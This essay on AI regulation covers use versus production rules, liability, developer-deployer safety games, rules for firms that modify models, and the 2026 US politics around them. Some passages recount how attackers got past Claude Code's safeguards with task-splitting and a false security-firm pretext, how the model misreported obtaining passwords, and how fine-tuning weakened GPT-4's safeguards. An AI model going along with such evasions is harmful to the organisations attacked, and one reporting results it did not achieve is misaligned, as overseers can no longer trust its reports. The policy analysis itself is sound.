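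Enforcement will be lenient at first. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 businesses get 60 days to correct a violation unless it is deliberate or repeated. The attorney general's office says it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objects that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The Chamber speaks for the businesses that would bear the cost, but its complaint that Colorado has published no estimate of that cost is fair. Without an estimate, nobody can say how large the paperwork burden that Mowshowitz predicted will be.

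A lawsuit adds to the uncertainty. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold because the developer xAI had sued over the earlier law. Zweifel-Keegan, writing six weeks later, still gave 1 January as the deadline for businesses.

### Four ways around a use rule

A business can avoid a use rule just by changing how it describes what it does. In New York, an employer escapes Local Law 144 if it can say that a manager plays the main part in each decision, even if the manager nearly always agrees with the software. In Europe, a provider may conclude that its CV tool isn't high-risk because it performs only a narrow administrative task. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, notes that the 2026 amendments reduced the registration requirements for providers who reach this conclusion. Colorado's officials have consulted on a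 low and a high bar for what it means to "materially influence" a decision. The low bar would make evasion harder, but it would also cover more businesses in which the software hardly affects decisions.

General-purpose models make these definitions harder to apply. According to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), policymakers built their rules around predictive AI, such as a program that scores loan applications, and many of the features they relied on matter less for generative AI. A company that buys a CV sorter knows it has a hiring tool, but it may not know that a chatbot is being used as one when a recruiter pastes in 40 CVs and asks for the best five.

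Criminals can evade rules on use by moving abroad more easily than employers can. An employer that hires in New York needs an office or staff there, so the city can fine it, but a swindler can defraud New Yorkers from a country whose police won't cooperate. The EU's AI Act applies to companies elsewhere if people in the EU use their systems' output, but European officials may be unable to collect a fine from a firm with no property in Europe. Rules on production are also hard to enforce against foreign developers, though a government can sometimes deny them chips. It can't put similar pressure on a swindler who needs only a laptop and a cheap subscription.

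Criminals can also hide who they are by opening accounts with stolen identities or buying access through a reseller. The person who receives a fraudulent email can't tell which model wrote it, but police may still be able to trace the account if the host keeps records.

Running an open-weight model on a private computer removes those records as well. This matters most for crimes that are otherwise hard to trace. An employer that ranks applicants on its own server still has a list of whom it hired and rejected, which a court can demand. A swindler still has to collect the money, but spies may leave much less evidence.

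### What a host can see

A developer that hosts its own model can enforce rules on use before officials act. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how developers publish lists of forbidden uses and can limit a customer's queries or close the account. Narayanan and Kapoor think that finding misuse in records of customers' queries is much easier than building a model that refuses it. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from the same account and at the attack that followed, while a model has to accept or refuse each request as it arrives.

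An espionage campaign in 2025 showed both the value and the limits of rules on use. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and disclosed it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in to make perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

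The attackers got past the model's safeguards by withholding context, much as Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted. They split the operation into small, innocent-looking technical tasks and told the model it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. Claude couldn't check that claim, but Anthropic's investigators could compare activity across accounts. Over about ten days they mapped the operation, closed accounts as they identified them, warned affected organisations and shared their findings with the authorities.

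By then the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets. Closing an account doesn't recover stolen data, and it didn't stop the attackers from opening another or going to a different company. Anthropic could also see only what happened on its own service. Nobody outside the company can say how many similar campaigns its monitoring missed, because a developer learns only about the misuse it detects. The model's errors gave the victims some protection, since it sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work.

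In 2025, the same group had reason to risk detection to use a leading hosted model. Today it could run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro without a host monitoring its use. It would need to own or rent chips. If it rented them, the cloud company could see that it was using a lot of compute without knowing what for.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring anyone who hosts a model for others, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This would stop criminals from moving to a careless host, although it wouldn't cover private use. It would also bring back some of the surveillance that worries Mowshowitz, because hosts would have to examine what their customers ask. Patients and lawyers share confidential information with these models, so the standards would need to limit who reads the records and how long the host keeps them.

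### Lawsuits after harm or rules before it

Fraud laws apply after the harm, while New York and Colorado tell businesses what to do beforehand. The legal economist Steven Shavell compared these approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Under liability, a company chooses its own precautions and pays damages if it hurts someone, whereas under regulation officials decide which precautions it must take.

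Suppose a company can spend $30,000 on checks that reduce the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. If the accident would do $1 million of harm, the checks prevent $50,000 of expected harm and are worth their cost. A company that faces only liability compares the $30,000 with what the checks would save it in damages:

Expected saving = fall in the chance of harm × chance of a successful suit × damages the company can pay

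| Company | Harm from an accident | Most it can pay | Chance of a successful suit | Expected saving | Does it pay for the checks? | Are they worth it to society? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | 100% | $50,000 | Yes | Yes |
| B | $1 million | $400,000 | 100% | $20,000 | No | Yes |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | 50% | $25,000 | No | Yes |
| D | $200,000 | $1 million | 100% | $10,000 | No | No |

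Liability gives the right result for companies A and D. Company B takes too little care because it would go bankrupt before it paid for all the harm, and company C does the same because its victims may never win a suit. A rule requiring the checks would make both companies take enough care, but it would also make company D spend $30,000 to prevent $10,000 of harm. Officials could exempt company D if they knew how little harm it could do, but often only the company knows.

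Shavell argued that liability works well when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, can pay for the harm they cause and expect their victims to sue. Rules work better when companies can't pay or are unlikely to be sued. He added that liability is often cheaper to run, because courts act only after someone has been harmed, while officials have to check every regulated company. He concluded that the two often work best together. In a companion paper, he showed that the required standard can be lower when rules are combined with liability than under rules alone, because the threat of a lawsuit leads the most dangerous companies to do more than the minimum.

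The main difficulty with relying on lawsuits to police hiring software is that rejected applicants seldom learn enough to sue, though most employers could pay damages and know how they use their tools. Disclosure is a sensible remedy if it reaches the applicant. New York let employers post the information on websites, where even trained students struggled to find it. Colorado will require employers to send an explanation to each person they turn down. Its law does not let applicants sue over a missing explanation, but those who receive one could use it as evidence in a discrimination case.

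A victim of foreign spying may discover the intrusion and even identify the spies, but still can't collect damages from a foreign intelligence service. The victim might sue the developer instead. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should morally bear some of the cost of misuse, since they profit from beneficial use, but they see no legal way to enforce this and no good understanding of how to divide the liability. A developer that had to pay for every phishing email written with its model would have a reason to monitor its customers more closely, but also to refuse many harmless requests.

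Like company B, a developer whose carelessness could help someone cause an epidemic would have too little reason to take care, even if it knew it would be sued.

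## What happens when only developers or only deployers are regulated?

A developer can train a model to avoid giving dangerous medical advice, and a hospital that builds a patient helpline on that model can add its own checks. If the law sets a safety standard for the hospital alone, the developer may leave more of the safety work to the hospital. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that such a rule can make the final product less safe than it would be without the rule.

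### A game between a developer and a deployer

The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the deployer or both. The two firms then agree how to split the revenue from the finished product. The developer builds the model and brings its safety to a level β₀, and the deployer then adapts the model and raises its safety to β₁. Either firm can withdraw if it expects to lose money, and then neither earns anything.

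In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × β₁. The developer gets a share δ of it and the deployer gets the rest. Their payoffs are:

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

U_G is the developer's payoff and U_D is the deployer's, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each. Cost rises with the square of the amount of safety work, so doubling the work quadruples the cost. Without regulation, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. The developer therefore supplies δr / 2c₀, and the deployer adds (1 − δ)r / 2c₁.

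These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper. Suppose the firms always split revenue equally, r is 2, and c₀ and c₁ are both 0.5. Each firm then earns 1 for every unit of final safety. The developer brings safety to 1, the deployer raises it to 2, and each makes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 1.8 for the deployer alone, below the 2 that the product already reaches. The developer knows that the deployer must now reach 1.8 whatever model it receives. It stops investing, because it then earns 1.8 at no cost, compared with 1.5 if it carries on as before. The deployer has to do all the work, which costs 0.5 × 1.8² = 1.62 and leaves it with 0.18. It has no reason to go beyond the floor, so final safety falls from 2 to 1.8. Adding a floor of 1 for the developer restores final safety to 2.

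| Floor for developer | Floor for deployer | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| None | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| None | 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.5 | 2.47 | 0 |
| 2 | None | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In this example, a safety floor between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the deployer makes the product less safe. A lower floor changes nothing, because the developer would earn less than 1.5 by relying on it. A floor of 2.5 makes the product safer, but the developer does only enough work to keep the deployer from withdrawing and takes all the profit.

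Safety floors of 2 for the developer and 4 for the deployer double the final safety and leave both firms richer. The firms could do the same work without a law, but they don't trust each other to do it. Once the developer has brought safety to 2, the deployer earns 2.5 by stopping at 3 and only 2 by going on to 4. The developer expects this, so it does less. Laufer and colleagues call regulating both firms a commitment device because it lets each rely on the other to do its part.

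Asheim and Harstad found that limits on fuel supply and fuel demand also work better together, but for a different reason. Using both steadies the fuel price, which makes countries less tempted to leave a climate treaty. In the AI game, both firms work on one product under one regulator, and the problem is that each firm can leave work to the other.

### When the paper expects rules to backfire

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the simple game, some floor for the deployer alone will backfire whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. A floor can backfire only if it is below the level of safety the firms would have reached without it. The range of harmful floors is narrower when the developer's share is small. If the developer received 10% of the revenue in the illustration, only floors between 1.9 and 2 would backfire.

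The loss of safety can also be small. In the paper's example, the firms reach a safety level of 0.5 without regulation and 0.49 when the deployer must meet a floor of 0.49. The floor has a larger effect on how the firms split revenue. They renegotiate after the regulator announces it, and the developer's share rises from 50% to about 88%.

A second proof shows that if the regulator sets a floor for each firm slightly above what that firm would have done anyway, and asks for the same extra effort from each, both firms earn more and the product is safer.

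The researchers also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. The rules that backfired were weak and fell mainly on the deployer. The safety level was 0.5 without regulation, and the firms' combined payoff was highest with a safety floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the deployer. But those floors didn't produce the safest products, so a regulator shouldn't simply adopt the floors that firms prefer.

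Another example has one developer and three deployers, each deployer in a different field. A floor of 1.2 for the deployers alone made the product less safe in two of the three fields. Adding a floor of 0.8 for the developer prevented this and made the least safe product safer.

### Does the result hold outside the model?

The model assumes that customers pay for safety. This is reasonable for a medical helpline, since a hospital may lose patients or face complaints if the advice is bad. It is less reasonable for harm to outsiders, such as the victims of a fraudulent email. If customers pay nothing to prevent a harm, neither firm in the model acts to prevent it without a rule, so a minimum safety standard for the deployer can't reduce safety. The result therefore has little bearing on harm to outsiders, which is the main reason for regulating AI.

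The model also measures safety as a single number, which assumes that either firm could do the other's work. Only the developer can isolate an AI model during its tests, and it can also train the model to refuse requests for help with weapons. A hospital can check whether the model's advice fits its patients, and the developer can't check every hospital's appointment system. When the two firms do different kinds of safety work, a rule for the deployer gives the developer less opportunity to pass work on, but it doesn't reduce the dangers that only the developer can address.

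Perfect enforcement is another strong assumption. In the illustration, once the developer has stopped investing, the deployer earns 0.5 by ignoring the floor of 1.8 and adding only 1, but 0.18 by complying. If it ignores the floor, final safety falls to 1. If the developer thinks the deployer has an 80% chance of complying, it expects to earn 1.64 by investing nothing, so it still stops. At 50%, it expects only 1.4 and keeps investing. Poor enforcement can therefore make the backfiring worse or prevent it, depending on how likely the developer thinks the deployer is to comply.

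Enforcement is far from perfect in practice. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies.

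Competition between developers could also prevent the backfiring. A deployer left with a payoff of 0.18 could get back to 1.5 by switching to a rival developer that still invests. This works only if deployers can tell how safe each model is. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the people who use a model know most about its purpose but may not know about faults that arose earlier in the supply chain.

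Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that serves several competing deployers, and finds that regulation does not backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues simplify costs and model bargaining and competition. The order of events probably matters too. In Tsoy's game, the developer invests before the firms agree on a fee, so a developer that leaves work to its customers has to charge them less. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, the firms agree on the split before the developer decides how much to do.

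The two models also make different predictions about a rule that applies only to developers. In the simple game, the deployer adds the same amount of safety whatever AI model it receives, so final safety rises by as much as the developer's contribution does. In Tsoy's model, deployers aim for a certain level of safety and do less when the developer does more. Suppose they want the equivalent of 100 batches of safety training data and the developer supplies 40, so they add 60. If a law makes the developer supply 70, they add 30, and the product is no safer. The law may still save money, because the developer's 70 batches serve every deployer.

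Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and, like Laufer and colleagues, assumes perfect enforcement. Neither paper tests its predictions on real firms. Both models imply that a weak standard for deployers achieves little at best, and that a developer may do too little about safety because other firms receive part of the benefit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes from the economics of accidents that if several parties can reduce a harm, any party not liable for it has too little reason to do so.

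### Deployers that make a model less safe

Real deployers can remove safety as well as add it, but the deployer in these models can only add it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines the risks from firms and individuals who modify someone else's AI model. They may train it further (fine-tuning) or connect it to tools and other software.

Some modifications weaken a model's safeguards. Williams and colleagues describe one experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions, and disguised what they were doing. In another, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened models' safeguards, so a small business could weaken them without noticing.

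Other modifications increase risk by making a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study of techniques for improving a model after its main training. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A security firm might use such techniques to make a model better at finding flaws in its clients' software, and a criminal could use the improved model to attack that software.

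There is less evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues found few confirmed cases, partly because investigators rarely establish whether someone had modified the model involved. They think it plausible that modified image generators produced some of the fake pornographic images reported in the press, but they don't know.

A developer can't test for every modification in advance. Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many apparently modified versions of others. The developer may not know what data a customer will use or what tools the customer will connect. The customer may not know how the developer trained the model or which changes would weaken its safeguards. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research on this "accountability horizon", meaning that a firm can see little of what happens outside its own contracts.

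### Rules for firms that modify models

A government can regulate the firms that modify models, or it can make the original developers guard against dangerous modifications. Williams and colleagues give examples of both.

| Aim | Duty on the firm that modifies the model | Duty on the original developer |
|---|---|---|
| Find new dangers | Test the modified model | Test likely modifications in advance |
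| Maintain safeguards | Replace any that it weakens | Monitor changes and cut off access if safeguards fail |
| Identify who is responsible | Register with the regulator | Check customers before allowing major changes |
| Share information | Update documents and report incidents | Explain the model's limits and which changes to avoid |
| Limit large changes | Show that the changes don't create unacceptable risk | Restrict fine-tuning above a set amount of compute |

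Direct rules let officials act against a firm that has made a model dangerous. But they could cover thousands of small businesses, many of which couldn't afford extensive tests or hire people qualified to run them. Some might ignore the rules because they didn't expect anyone to check.

Regulating only the original developers involves fewer companies. Several developers already monitor customers or limit fine-tuning, though neither measure works for open-weight models. For hosted models, a cautious developer might ban useful changes or keep long records of customers' conversations. A developer could also evade a ban on training with certain data by setting up a subsidiary to do the training, unless the law treated the two as one company.

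Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original developers and the firms that modify their models, then requiring the developers to plan for modifications. They would regulate the modifying firms directly only if serious risks remained. Even then, a firm would face duties only if it modified a model the law already covered, and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had another reason to think the new version might be unacceptably dangerous. The firm would have to register and show that it had kept the risk acceptable, perhaps by adding safeguards or using the model only in a restricted setting.

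The EU relies more on compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a firm that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about what 1,100 H100 chips can do in 90 days. Such a firm has to document only its own changes and new training data. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, but it will base its enforcement on them.

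This test spares most small firms, but it measures danger poorly if fine-tuning that costs less than 1% as much as the original training can remove safeguards or greatly improve a model. The Commission has some room to look beyond compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the one-third figure is only indicative, and that the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

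For high-risk systems such as CV-sorting software, the AI Act requires a new assessment if someone changes the system's intended purpose or changes it in a way that may affect its compliance (*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, 2026). According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), whoever makes such a substantial modification takes on the legal duties of the system's provider. This test matches the danger better than counting operations does, but each firm has to judge whether its own change is substantial.

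### Lessons from medicines, aircraft and chemicals

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) answers the argument that AI rules should cover only use by pointing out that governments in many industries regulate more than one stage of a product's life. Williams and colleagues examine how some of these industries handle changes to a product that regulators have already approved.

AI rules could require a firm that modifies a model to show that its version is at least as safe as the original. Drug regulators have similar rules. A company that makes a generic medicine must show that it is equivalent to the original, which in the United States includes having the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. European and British regulators let a company make minor changes to an approved drug if it notifies them, but it needs permission for changes that could affect the drug's safety, quality or effectiveness.

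A major change to a certified aircraft, such as new wingtips to save fuel, requires a supplemental certificate. The applicant has to show that the whole aircraft is still safe, because a sound part can make a plane unstable. A very extensive redesign may need a new certificate. These rules are a useful precedent for AI, since a harmless tool can become dangerous when a firm connects it to a capable model.

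Both comparisons assume that someone approved the original product. The American state laws on frontier AI require no such approval, so a firm that modified a model would often have no official standard to compare it with. Aviation regulators can also ground a modified plane, whereas AI regulators may never learn that someone has fine-tuned an open-weight model at home.

The rules for chemicals and food give suppliers more responsibility for what their customers do. Under EU law, companies that sell certain ingredients for explosives must check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and must report suspicious purchases. American makers of food additives have to tell food companies how to use the additives safely. A developer that hosts its model could likewise check customers who want to make major changes to it and tell them which changes to avoid. Developers could do little of this for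 models with open weights.

EU food law also requires each business to record who supplied a product and which business bought it. If an ingredient is contaminated, officials can trace it to the source and then find the other foods that contain it. Williams and colleagues suggest that firms keep similar records of which model they started with and how they changed it. After a serious incident, officials could find out whether the fault lay in the original model and, if so, warn other firms that had built on it.

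## Which kind of rule can win and keep political support?

Some climate policy researchers think limits on fuel supply have four political advantages over limits on emissions. People can see a coal mine and what it does to the local air and water, while carbon dioxide is abstract and much of its damage falls on other countries and later generations. Voters expect a limit on mining to cost the mining company, but expect a carbon price to raise their own bills. A ban on new mines can split the industry, because owners of existing mines gain from having fewer competitors. Governments can also check each other's mines more easily than each other's emissions, which helps them trust an agreement and tighten it over time.

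Even in climate policy, the evidence for some of these claims is indirect. North Americans seem to prefer taxes on extracting fossil fuels to taxes on using energy. This preference fits the argument but may have other explanations.

### What Americans want

Most Americans want tighter control of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites an October survey in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation.

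These figures are little help in deciding whether to regulate the production of AI models or their use. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC pollsters that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The first is largely a job for developers, while the second mostly concerns employers who use AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half gave the same priority to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

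*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. This result bears more directly on production, but respondents didn't have to give anything up to oppose superintelligence. Someone who opposes it may still object to a cap on training that delays a better medical chatbot.

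### Data centres as a visible target

Data centres are more visible than models because they are very large buildings with high electricity bills. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that they went against the industry in 40 of them, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception.

More than half of the data centre measures were in Ohio. Conneaut and three other Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Piqua and others banned all data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new data centres.

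The complaints are mostly local. Trapnell mentions water, electricity, land and noise. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds that Black environmental organisers have fought such projects for years. In Texas, the argument was also about tax. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the state's sales tax exemption for data centres may cost nearly $3.3 billion. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, wants to end the exemption. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

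A ban on data centres can unite people worried about their electricity bills with people who fear superintelligence. Campaigns to keep coal and oil in the ground work in much the same way. A farmer worried about a well can join someone worried about the climate, and neither has to persuade the other.

But the alliance may not last if companies answer the local complaints. A data-centre owner can pay for its own power supply, install quieter cooling and give up its tax break, and still train the same models. Schneier and Sanders propose similar requirements for data-centre developers, who would have to match their consumption with new clean energy, install energy storage and pay host communities for each megawatt-hour. These rules would address much of what voters complained about without limiting what anyone trains.

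Developers can also get around local bans. By the earlier figures for H100 chips, a site drawing 25 megawatts before cooling could run about 19,000 of them and perform roughly 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is well above the EU's threshold and somewhat below California's. A developer that wants more computing power can build in a neighboring county.

If enough places refuse data centres at once, the effect is national. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology shares fell on fears of a slower buildout. A slowdown on that scale would limit AI production more than any American law on models does, although many of the people who voted for it were concerned about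 their water supply. The slowdown would also hold back harmless uses of AI.

### Who pays, and who objects

Voters see a production control as a cost to a rich technology company. The control later affects them too, through higher prices or delayed products, but few will trace these back to the rule. The cost of a use rule falls first on banks, hospitals and recruiters, which operate in every legislator's district.

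This may help explain the delays to broad use rules in Colorado and the EU, though missing technical standards also held up the European ones.

Production controls, by contrast, affect a few companies so heavily that each has good reason to fight them. Officials can also reverse them with a single decision, as the US government did with its controls on Nvidia's H20 chip.

Venture investors have their own reasons to prefer use rules. They own stakes in many young companies that might want to train a model, and a use rule puts more of the cost on those companies' customers. Perault's essay for the investment firm a16z made the public-spirited case for use rules. A more cynical reading is that "regulate use" can mean passing hardly any new law, because fraud and discrimination are already illegal.

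### What the campaign money bought

The founders of a16z, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes an effort to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Overriding state law could remove rules on use as well as production, so the network's goals go beyond shifting regulation from production to use.

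A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to it, though Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred its donations from being spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

The industry did split, but not quite as the climate researchers' argument would suggest. In their example, existing producers support a limit because it keeps newcomers out. Here, two of the leading developers, or at least their money, ended up on different sides. OpenAI's position is more complicated than its president's donations suggest. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* recounts that an OpenAI executive told Politico the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems.

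The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, and the industry's money may have contributed to his defeat, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. It lost all three of the competitive races it entered, including a Senate race in South Carolina where two of its groups had spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat her, had called her "Data Center Darline" during the race. The Democrats that Public First backed won, but most of its Republicans lost.

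That pattern suggests party mattered more than either network's money. Leading the Future's three losing candidates were all Republicans, in an election where Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage cautions that the effect of AI spending is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

Analysts also disagree about how much AI itself mattered. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, published by The Information, attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about technology. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The exit poll doesn't settle this because the question combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity prices would have given the same answer as one afraid of losing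 control of AI.

The election may still change what lawmakers dare to do. A super PAC influences many politicians it never spends money on, because they fear becoming its next target. Hashim expects that fear to fade and predicts that Congress will pass a law in early 2027 requiring tests and approval for the most powerful models. The bill would need President Trump's signature or a veto override. Irwin and colleagues are less sure that the Democrats will hold together, since they won with many different kinds of candidate and little agreement on AI.

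### Capture on both sides

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Production controls carry this risk because they involve so few companies and officials often depend on those companies' expertise.

Just Security cites as an example Trump's executive order of June 2026, which asked agencies to design a framework for reviewing new models "with AI developers" and mentioned no other group. The order gives "trusted partners" early access to powerful models but doesn't say who qualifies. One law firm promptly advised companies to approach the agencies and seek that status. Large developers with friends in government may prefer such a system to a clear law because they can influence each decision and keep competitors out.

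Large developers can also gain from clear rules. A $20 million safety evaluation would be a nuisance to a developer with billions in revenue but might bankrupt a start-up. A large developer that asks for regulation may still be sincere, since a rule can make the public safer and the developer richer, but its possible gain is a reason to check whom the rule exempts. The American state laws exempt smaller developers from most duties, so they would do little to drive start-ups out of business.

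Investors can also capture a production control by weakening it. An early draft of the June order gave the government 90 days to review a model. Media reports say that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar until March, helped persuade Trump to hold back the draft. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Sacks dropped his opposition after officials cut the period to 30 days.

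With use rules, capture is more likely to happen in the definitions. A trade association that persuades officials to exclude "narrow administrative tasks" can free thousands of its members from a rule, and few of the public will notice. Data-centre permits are also open to capture, because a small town may have to negotiate with one of the richest companies in the world. Schneier and Sanders describe a case in Britain where a data-centre company obtained more than £200 million in public guarantees, then retreated from its promises to use renewable energy.

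### The US government takes two models off the market

The Commerce Department wrote a rule on exporting model weights in the last days of the Biden administration, but never enforced it and has since removed it. When officials used export controls to stop a model in June 2026, they did so with a letter to one company.

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April was the immediate cause of the executive order Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, the National Security Agency tests a model's hacking abilities by a classified method and decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The government then gets access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with its trusted partners. Just Security points out that the order sets no date for wider release. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

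Ten days later, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for the general public, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces the decision to a report, apparently from Amazon, of a way around Fable's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the model should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences.

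Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the models' return to 1 July, so customers went without them for almost three weeks. Meanwhile, OpenAI changed its plans for GPT-5.6. It released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had requested this. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

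The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished the framework for future reviews in early August but declined to publish it. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information.

Judged by speed alone, enforcement at a narrow point succeeded here. With one letter, officials got two models removed from the market in every country, without inspectors abroad or evidence about any particular user. New York City's use rule for hiring software, by contrast, produced two complaints in two years.

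Nobody outside the government could tell what standard Anthropic had failed to meet. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump and co-author of the proposal to regulate developers as whole companies, argues in FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the executive order had in effect created a compulsory licence. He thinks nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for getting it.

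Without a published standard, people also can't tell a safety decision from a punishment. In February, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration deny that this dispute influenced the June directive, and they may be right, but the public can't check.

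The Center for American Progress, which is critical of Trump, says an administration could use such a power to distort an election by secretly naming its own party's national committee a trusted partner and denying the other party the same access. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) similarly objects in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that government power over AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten protected speech.

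Government review has defenders too. One senior official told Axios (*Trump's shadow AI policy*, 2026) that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who signed the letter, was "fixing a problem". Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, because private companies shouldn't decide alone what risks everyone else must bear. But it calls the June system the worst version of a licence, since officials acted after release and without a formal test. Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

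Many of these critics therefore object to the procedure more than to the power itself. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote to overturn the restriction. This would keep most of the speed, because officials could still act first in an emergency, but they would have to give reasons afterwards. Ball's proposal to cover companies based on their research spending solves a different part of the problem, because companies would know in advance whether the law applies to them. However, a spending threshold can't be used to determine when a particular model is safe to release.

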